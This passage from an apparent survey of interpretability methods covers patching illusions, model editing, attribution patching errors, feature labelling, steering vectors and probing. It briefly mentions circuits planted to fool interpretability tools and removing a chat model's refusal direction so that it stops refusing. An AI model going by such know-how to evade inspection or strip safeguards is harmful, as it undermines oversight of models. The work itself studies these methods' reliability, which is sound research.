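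A model edit can change a layer's output in the same way as a subspace patch. ROME, introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, overwrites a fact by changing the output matrix W of one MLP to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. On an activation h, this adds (b·h)a to the layer's usual output. The vector b makes the edit respond to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. A subspace patch that replaces the component of h along a unit vector u with that of another activation s adds ((s − h)·u)Wu. If a = ((s − h)·u)Wu and b·h = 1, the edit and the patch change the layer's output identically at that token. The edit also applies to every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to their results.

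The correspondence also holds approximately in reverse. For ROME edits in layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues constructed interventions on a single direction that closely matched the edits. When they removed the disconnected part, every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model gives the new answer with probability 1.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already questioned what a successful edit proves. Researchers often trace a fact to a layer by patching, edit that layer, and treat the edit's success as confirmation of the tracing. Hase and colleagues pointed out that this does not show whether edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, whether the chosen layer is necessary, or whether another layer would work better. They found that the editing method ROME could also change a fact in layers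 where tracing had not located it. Dormant pathways could explain this, since an edit can build a new route to the answer in a layer that played no part in recalling the old one.

The new route is no problem for someone who only wants the model to answer "Rome", because an edit is meant to change the model. The illusion arises when someone infers from a successful edit that the edited layer stored the fact.

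### The reply, and what survives of it

Wu and colleagues criticised the test for disconnected parts. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is the genuine direction. But a direction is disconnected if it is perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1), and some mixtures of the second and third units are. The genuine direction therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from input 5 into input 1 along the remainder, the output was 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. Only a fifth of the effect remained, so the test seems to reject the one direction it should accept.

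The figure of 1.8 comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2) in the patching formula without normalising it from its length of about 0.45. The formula requires a vector of length one, and Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the *subspace* that the remainder spans, which means using (0, 2, 1)/√5. The difference (4, 0, 4) has a projection of 4/√5 on that vector, so the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8). The hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect survives. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that normalising would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example normalising removes the illusion.

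This doesn't make the test work in the small network, because the illusory direction also passes. Its remainder is also a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so normalising it gives the same patch and the same output of 5. When a network has one output, only one direction remains after the disconnected components are removed, so the test cannot distinguish between directions that reduce to it. The test also fails without normalising, because the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%, when the genuine one should keep more. Wu and colleagues' calculation fails, but the three-unit network is still a bad place to demonstrate the test.

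The objection is weaker in GPT-2, where the remainder can point anywhere in a space of 768 dimensions, so different directions can give different results, as they did in the IOI experiment. Wu and colleagues are right that a faithful direction need not be perpendicular to the disconnected ones, because inputs also change activations in ways that later layers ignore. With a normalised remainder, the test checks whether the part of a direction that reaches the output also varies with the feature, which seems the right thing to check. It does not penalise a direction merely for having a disconnected part.

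Their deeper objection is that the effect is "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". In the small network, the part of the hidden state along (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x to the output, and the part along (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x. One can therefore describe the network as computing x − x + x, in which case the mixture carries a real copy of x that another component cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between illusory and genuine is artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They argue that real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP with the residual stream, and MLPs and attention heads appear to do different work. Calling the effect an illusion therefore depends partly on the reasonable assumption that a model's components are meaningful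 units.

Wu and colleagues also thought the IOI evidence was weak. Interchange accuracy for the MLP patches ranged from 0% to 4.2%, while GPT-2 small gets about 91.6% of these sentences right, and they read such a low score as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own study of Alpaca, another language model, scores were around 85%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share the position signal, so one of them can shift the model's confidence considerably without flipping its answer. Wu and colleagues' own results partly support this. Directions fitted to single attention heads in layer 8 all scored 0%, even for heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the signal. Those two heads together scored under 20%. A component that matters can therefore score near zero. The dispute over GPT-2 is fairly narrow. Both teams conclude that the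 layer 8 MLP carries little information about name position, but they disagree over whether a patch that halves the logit difference would mislead anyone about that.

The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that this aligns the network with a trivial model that always returns the answer from the other run, and that many directions could produce this alignment. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against distributed alignment search when researchers fit the method to many examples and test it on others. The objection matters less for the link to editing, since ROME also edits one fact at a time.

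Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version of the original paper. That version keeps the term "illusion", and Makelov and colleagues report there that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. They thus partly accept the view that bad fitting is to blame. Overfitting doesn't explain the IOI result, however, because they obtained it on held-out sentences.

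### How often interventions leave the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tests more generally whether interventions produce activations that a network would not produce itself. It covers three popular methods: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. For each method, it compares the distribution of activations after the intervention with the natural distribution, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The baseline is the distance between two sets of natural activations. The intervened activations were farther from the natural ones than this baseline, even for simple patches along one average direction that score well on behaviour.

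So the condition that makes dormant pathways possible is common and not peculiar to one method. But leaving the normal range does not by itself make a result illusory. In the three-unit network, natural hidden states always have the form (x, 0, x). The illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1) and the genuine patch produces (1, 0, 5). Both break the pattern, but only the illusory patch misidentifies the unit that carries x. Distance from normal activations is therefore a useful warning, but rejecting every patch that exceeds the baseline would also discard good evidence.

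Following the patch through the network gives more specific evidence than an overall distance, because it shows which pathway the patch activated. In the IOI experiment, Makelov and colleagues measured what the layer 8 MLP wrote along the direction that the name movers read. Without a patch, this barely depended on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended on the order strongly and in the opposite direction.

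### When a backup hides a real cause

An intervention can also activate a pathway that hides an effect. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that when researchers ablate a component of a large language model, later components that are normally dormant can partly compensate for its loss.

Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the right answer. Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 3 if A is missing. Removing A lowers the score from 4 to 3, so A appears to contribute 1 even though it supplied all 4. If B were a perfect substitute and added 4, removing A would change nothing. Removing B alone also changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one component at a time could conclude that neither matters. The researcher would have to remove both to see that the answer depends on them.

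The IOI circuit has components of this sort, a class of "backup name mover" heads that Wang and colleagues found to behave somewhat like the name movers. Single ablations can therefore mislead in a circuit that many studies use as a test case. Testing combinations of heads soon requires many runs, because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs, and a backup may itself have a backup.

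Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can measure what a component contributes directly to the answer in an undisturbed run and compare it with the effect of removing the component. A large direct contribution with a small ablation effect suggests that something is compensating. This check misses components that work mainly by influencing later ones, such as the heads that write the name-position signal, so a small direct contribution doesn't show that a component does nothing.

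A small effect from ablating A is good evidence that the model would still get the answer without A, but it is misleading as evidence that the model does not use A when nothing has been removed. A safety team that wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about the backups, while a team that wants to explain an answer the model has already given needs to know what A did in that run.

### When researchers estimate a patch instead of running it

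Activation patching requires a separate run for each component tested, which soon becomes too slow for large models. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that finds how sensitive an output is to each activation. If M(a) is the model's score when a component has activation a, and a patch would change that activation by δ, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching approximates it by ∇M·δ, the slope at a multiplied by the change.

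Estimating an intervention's effect as the slope times the change δ is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant over that change. If M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 4. The error comes mainly from curvature, which contributes ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In this example, that term is 4, which accounts for the whole error. In a network, higher-order terms usually contribute too.

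Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was lowest, at 7.4%, for Gemma-2-2B on a task that requires comparing numbers, and highest, at 68.7%, for the model they call Pythia-410M on factual recall. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, it was 18.1%.

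An average can obscure large errors for individual components. GPT-2 small has a head in layer 4, L4H11, that helps with the IOI task by detecting the repeated name. Actual patching ranks it 7th among the attention heads, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would therefore leave it out of the circuit. Backup components can cause the same kind of false negative by compensating for an intervention, but here the cause is a coarse approximation.

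Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the curvature of the rest of the network after the patch, rather than from the non-linear function inside the component itself. This downstream curvature was between 2 and 66 times the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

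One proposal is to estimate the downstream curvature directly, which takes one additional backward pass, and to split large patches into several smaller steps. With five steps, the error for GPT-2 small on the IOI task dropped from 18.1% to 3.0%. A single step can increase the error when the patch is large. For Pythia-410M on the same task, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%. Factual recall stayed difficult, with errors between 32% and 64% even after five steps.

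Attribution patching can still be useful as a first screen despite these errors. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it picked out 95% of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. Zhang and Wang also offer a score for flagging unreliable results, which divides the estimated curvature term by the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only about a third of the flagged components were that far off. The score for L4H11 was 1.32, well above the cut-off.

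Zhang and Wang treat activation patching as the correct answer, as do most researchers who work on faster approximations. Their correction brings the estimate closer to the patch's actual effect, so the estimate shares any flaws in patching itself. If a backup component hides the effect of the patched one, or the patch opens a dormant pathway, even a perfect approximation will reproduce the misleading result.

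### Images that take a different route

Feature visualization changes the input instead of editing the activations directly, but it can go wrong in a similar way. The optimiser that builds the image does not favour images that resemble photographs unless the researcher adds constraints.

Suppose a unit's response is n + 10q, where n measures a pattern that is common in photographs and q measures a pattern that never occurs in them. On photographs q is always zero, so the unit responds only to the first pattern. An optimiser that can choose any n and q with n² + q² = 1 will make q ten times as large as n, and the resulting image will show almost only the second pattern. Here q corresponds to the dormant direction, and the optimiser finds it for the same reason that distributed alignment search finds such directions, which is that the objective rewards a strong response regardless of how the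 network produces it.

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can deliberately build a circuit into a trained network to fool interpretability methods. For instance, the circuit could detect whether an image looks synthetic and, if it does, switch a unit to a different response. A visualization of that unit would then show whatever the designer wanted, while the unit behaved normally on photographs. Makelov and colleagues noted the similarity to their own result, particularly to fact editing, where a researcher also adds a route that the original network did not use.

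A deliberately planted circuit shows only that feature visualisation can be fooled. Ordinary image networks also process optimised images through different paths from natural ones, even when both activate the same unit, and this finding matters more for everyday practice. An optimised image that strongly activates a "dog" unit may therefore reveal little about how the network recognises a dog in a photograph, even if it correctly shows what would activate the unit most.

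Researchers can check whether optimised images excite a unit in the same way as natural images by comparing the activations that both produce in earlier layers, using images that excite the unit equally. If the two groups differ much more than two groups of natural images do, the optimised images are poor evidence about how the unit responds to natural inputs. Using the photographs that activate the unit most strongly instead avoids this problem, but those photographs depend on the collection searched, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with neuron 221.

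## Data that show only part of what a feature does

An interpretation can be wrong even if the researcher leaves the network unedited and uses only real photographs or ordinary text. Researchers study a feature on a sample of inputs and then make a claim about all inputs, but the sample may leave out much of what the feature does. It may contain only the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, found three different meanings for neuron 221 when they looked at the sentences that activated it most in three collections. The sample may also mix groups of inputs that the network handles differently, so that an average describes none of them, or it may come entirely from a single template or corpus.

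### The strongest examples and the rest of the range

Researchers usually name a feature from the inputs that activate it most. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its method with two existing sets of labels. The first was made by sampling 15 inputs from each feature's 1,000 highest activations. The second comes from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, whose exact procedure is apparently undocumented but also seems to start from the top examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labelling, labels each feature from its ten highest-activating sentences.

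Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most strongly. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and a standard set of 50,000 test images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. Then they ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, starting from the top. If the changes were the same size on every image, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

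| Images counted, from the strongest activation down | Average share of a neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 contributes nearly nine times as much to the effect as an average image, but together those 15 account for less than 1% of it. MILAN, a published labelling method, uses only those 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, uses 100. The problem is smaller in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer.

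These figures may exaggerate how evenly a neuron's useful effects are spread across its activations. The total counts every change regardless of sign, so small incidental changes on thousands of images add up, and setting a neuron to zero can push the network outside its normal range. But the weaker activations are also meaningful. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

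*Don't trust your eyes* (2023), in which Geirhos and colleagues planted a deceptive circuit, says that someone could also construct a network whose top natural images mislead. Its theoretical limits on feature visualization apply to top examples too. Knowing which inputs give a function its largest values tells us little about its values on other inputs.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features can also miss weaker activations when they are written only from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write labels for more than 500 features, sometimes from these top examples alone and sometimes from examples across the whole activation range. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and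 100 that did not. Labels written from top examples were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of those that did, especially those that activated it weakly.

For example, when the model was given only one feature's top examples, it wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, it wrote a broader label that covered them. A second model then used the labels to judge which passages activated the feature, and it was right 74% of the time with the narrow label and 93% with the broad one. Given the weaker examples, the feature may partly track the spelling of a word, which a reader wouldn't guess from the narrow label.

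Sampling the whole activation range can also make a label worse. For another feature, top examples gave a clear label about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 89%. Examples from across the range gave a vague one about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 54%, little better than guessing. On average, labels from the wider samples still scored higher. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reasonable compromise, showing the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

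### Averages that hide subgroups

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts with and without an intervention and records the change in logit difference on each. In the constructed cases below, the prompts fall into two equal groups.

| Effect on 500 prompts | Effect on the other 500 | Mean effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle case, the mean is (500 × 2 + 500 × 0)/1,000 = 1, and the researcher might conclude that the intervention raises the score on this task. That is false for half the prompts, and in the bottom row the intervention lowers the score on half of them. A significance test wouldn't reveal these differences between prompts. In the middle case, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03, so the result would be highly significant, and adding more prompts in the same proportions would make it more so.

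*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a real example from indirect object identification (IOI). IOI prompts come in two word orders. The correct name comes first in ABBA prompts ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and second in BABA prompts ("Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). The author and a colleague found a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important when they measured its causal effect over the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. The author still expected the wider circuit they had found to hold up, but had not tested this rigorously.

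Later work on GPT-2 small is evidence that the split is not limited to one feature. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals each attention head needs to attend where it does. The circuits fell into two clean clusters, ABBA and BABA. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, received very different signals in the two clusters. In BABA prompts, four earlier heads marked the right name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal cannot pick out the right name in ABBA prompts, where the name comes first, and there the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues call the model-written descriptions suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them.

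Steering vectors are a second case. Researchers add these directions to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested them on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which displayed the target behaviour. The researchers computed the vector v as the average difference between the activations for the two answers, then added λv for seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5. They fitted a line to the logit difference in favour of the target answer as a function of λ, and used its slope to measure how well steering works.

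Because every question uses the same values of λ, the slope of the average line equals the average of the questions' slopes. A clearly positive average slope can therefore hide many negative ones. In several datasets, almost half the questions moved in the wrong direction. In the 2024 note's example, a dataset on support for gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly with λ while a significant fraction of the questions moved the opposite way. Someone who looked only at the average curve would conclude that the vector represented the behaviour in general.

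The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. It also suggests guessing a factor that might divide the prompts, such as word order, and calculating how much of the variance it explains. In the constructed cases above, the factor would explain all the variance. The note acknowledges that both methods have limits. Variance can be high for harmless reasons, and a researcher who tries many factors until one fits, or removes awkward prompts until the variance falls, is doing something close to p-hacking.

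### Circuits found on one template

A result that holds on every prompt in a dataset may fail elsewhere if the researcher wrote all the prompts to one pattern. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so both names appear twice and discarding repeated names leaves nothing. A second variant adds another sentence about Mary, so the right answer is the name that appears most often.

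They then compared the full model with the isolated circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompts | Full model | Isolated circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model performed worse on the new prompts, though it still ranked the right name above the wrong one about 89% of the time when both names appeared twice. The circuit's performance barely dropped, and on the last variant its logit difference was more than twice the model's.

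The cause was the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace every path outside it with its average over many prompts. The original template repeats only the wrong name, so the circuit's connections to the heads that detect repetition start only from that name's second mention. The new prompts repeat the right name too, and in the full model several of these heads respond about equally to both repeats. In the isolated circuit, averaging has cut the path from the right name's repeat, so the heads can respond only to the wrong name, which is the one the circuit needs to suppress. Isolating the circuit therefore gives it part of the answer, and this could not be seen on the original prompts because they repeated only one name.

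The mistake came partly from the data and partly from the intervention, and replacing the data exposed it. Much of the original finding still holds. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they recovered all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 extra connections for one variant and 20 for the other. Their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well seems fair for the list of components, but the three-step procedure is too simple, and the enlarged circuits reach a faithfulness of only about 0.77.

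### Dictionaries trained on one corpus

The choice of data matters both when researchers train a dictionary and when they look for examples of its features. The training data matter because a sparse autoencoder has a limited number of entries, and training favors using them for whatever is common.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 entries and the same settings, but one was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection that they describe as web text, and the other on 400 million tokens from logs of chatbot conversations. They then checked whether each dictionary could reconstruct the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier work had shown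 that removing this direction makes chat models stop refusing.

The web-text dictionary and the chat dictionary were fairly similar on ordinary measures. On chat data, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance in activations and the chat dictionary explained 81%. But they differed greatly on refusal, where it took more than 32 entries of the web-text dictionary to match one entry of the chat dictionary. The chat dictionary's most relevant entries activated at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The web-text dictionary's most relevant entries activated at the end of the assistant's replies, or on line breaks in text that was often about chemistry. A researcher with only the web-text dictionary might have wrongly concluded that the model had no clear refusal feature.

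Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version from before chat training. The dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. However, they trained only one dictionary on each combination, and dictionaries vary by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries with 131,000 entries, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. Chance could account for some of the gap on refusal, but it is less likely to account for all of it, since chat data did better with both versions of the model.

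The choice of text used to study a feature can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9b, and 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never activated, so a feature that looks dead on one corpus may activate on another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares labels across four corpora using only features that activate in all four, which makes the comparison fair but excludes the features that depend most on their corpus.

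### Testing on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended checking an interpretation on several datasets, which is a good way to catch narrow features. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They picked the best features using SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. These features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD.

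The researchers then tested the same features on other answerable and unanswerable questions. Several did well on simple equations, where "unanswerable" means that a variable has no stated value. Some did well on another reading dataset, but most did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. If the researchers had stopped at SQuAD, they might have reported an answerability feature when they had found something closer to a SQuAD feature. The dictionary for an earlier layer did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and a test about celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had missed them.

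Extra datasets help less when they all share the same bias. The 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues used covered very different behaviours, but every question offered two options, labelled (A) and (B), and in many of them the options were "Yes" and "No". The researchers randomised which letter went with the target behaviour, but this only kept the letter's effect out of the average. Steering still worked better when the target answer had one letter rather than the other, or was "Yes" rather than "No", and for some datasets these two factors explained much of the variation between questions. The favoured letter differed between datasets, so no general correction would remove the effect. Splitting any of the 40 datasets by letter reveals it, but adding another dataset in the same format would not.

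*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the features have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length one, and both always have strength 1, a dictionary can rebuild the activation a + b perfectly with two entries, at a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single entry pointing along a + b, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training favours the single entry, which matches neither feature. More data of the same kind would not change this, but a few hundred examples in which a appears without b might.

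### Explanations that are right for their own domain

An explanation arguably does not have to cover every input. The feature from the 2024 note may be a good BABA feature, and a circuit traced on one prompt may be correct for that prompt. Franco and colleagues treat this narrow scope as an advantage, because circuits for single prompts revealed differences that a circuit for the whole task would have blurred. On this view, the researcher claimed too much from data that were fine.

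Claims about a feature should probably state the domain they cover. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what different findings about refusal would support. If a researcher changes an activation and the model refuses more often, this shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the finding will carry over to new jailbreaks. Even a correct account of why the model answered one prompt doesn't extend to others without a further model of how the inputs relate.

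A local explanation is more useful if people can tell in advance which inputs it covers. Word order is a good boundary because a reader can easily see whether a new IOI prompt is ABBA or BABA. The boundaries in Pythia-160M are harder to use because its circuits formed many small clusters according to the wording of the prompt. An explanation might apply to sentences that begin with "While" but not to those that begin with "Then". There may be larger patterns. In a multilingual model, IOI circuits grouped first by word order and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits, although this rests on only six pairs of languages. For neuron 136 in ResNet-50, "responds to skiing at its highest activations" is accurate and has a clear boundary, but it doesn't explain why the neuron is moderately active on a photograph of a dog.

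## Probes and learned alignments that supply the structure themselves

A model fitted to a network's activations can supply structure that the network does not have, even when the researcher chose the inputs well and left the network unedited. Probes carry this risk because researchers train them on labels for the property they hope to find. Distributed alignment search carries it too, although it tests its findings by intervening on the network.

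### How a probe can learn the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators had marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

1. Run the network on each sentence, with its weights frozen, and save the activation h for each word.
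2. Pair each activation with the word's tag.
3. Fit a classifier to the pairs. A linear probe computes 45 scores, Ah + b, and converts them into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b until the right tag usually gets the highest one.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not train on.

After training on 39,832 sentences, the linear probe tagged 97.2% of words with the correct part of speech. It could reach this accuracy by reading off an arrangement by part of speech in ELMo's activations, or, if ELMo only preserves each word's identity, by learning the tag each word usually has in the training data.

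To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog", for example, might always count as tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Nothing in ELMo's training could have led it to group words this way, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They then defined

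selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task, but it learned random rules almost as well. Shrinking it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 did not noticeably reduce its accuracy and greatly increased its selectivity, the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on random rules. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on random rules, a selectivity of −0.7.

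Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and other researchers had taken this difference to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there can rely on it more.

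Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word's real tag depends on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control tag never changes. The best model for a control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information that determines the random tags. The objection seems right, because the tags depend on word identity, which most networks preserve. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations, and reports that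 this needs no tuning for selectivity. Low selectivity therefore suggests that the probe could have produced the accuracy by itself, but it does not prove that the network lacks the property.

Researchers still use this idea, choosing controls to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 by chance. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B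 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

### Information that the network holds but does not use

A selective probe can still mislead, because a network may hold information it doesn't use in its answers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network on 69,652 sentence pairs selected so that the main verbs were all in the past tense and tense could not help with the judgment. They trained another on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense.

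For the simplest type of network, the probe was 82.2% accurate when tense was useless for the network's task and 82.4% accurate when the task could use it (guessing gives 50%). The probe could not have reached this accuracy by memorising verbs, because the verbs in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences. The automatic rule for tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only about 89% of the time, so the past-tense data probably included some sentences in other tenses. Even so, the two accuracies are so close that whether the task could use tense cannot have mattered much.

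Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the simplest network fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That was still above chance, and networks with random initial vectors encoded tense about equally well whether or not they could use it for the task.

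They then built an artificial task that didn't involve tense or word vectors. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still identify the strings containing "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

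Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, projected the activations so that this classifier could no longer detect it, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

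| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
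| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

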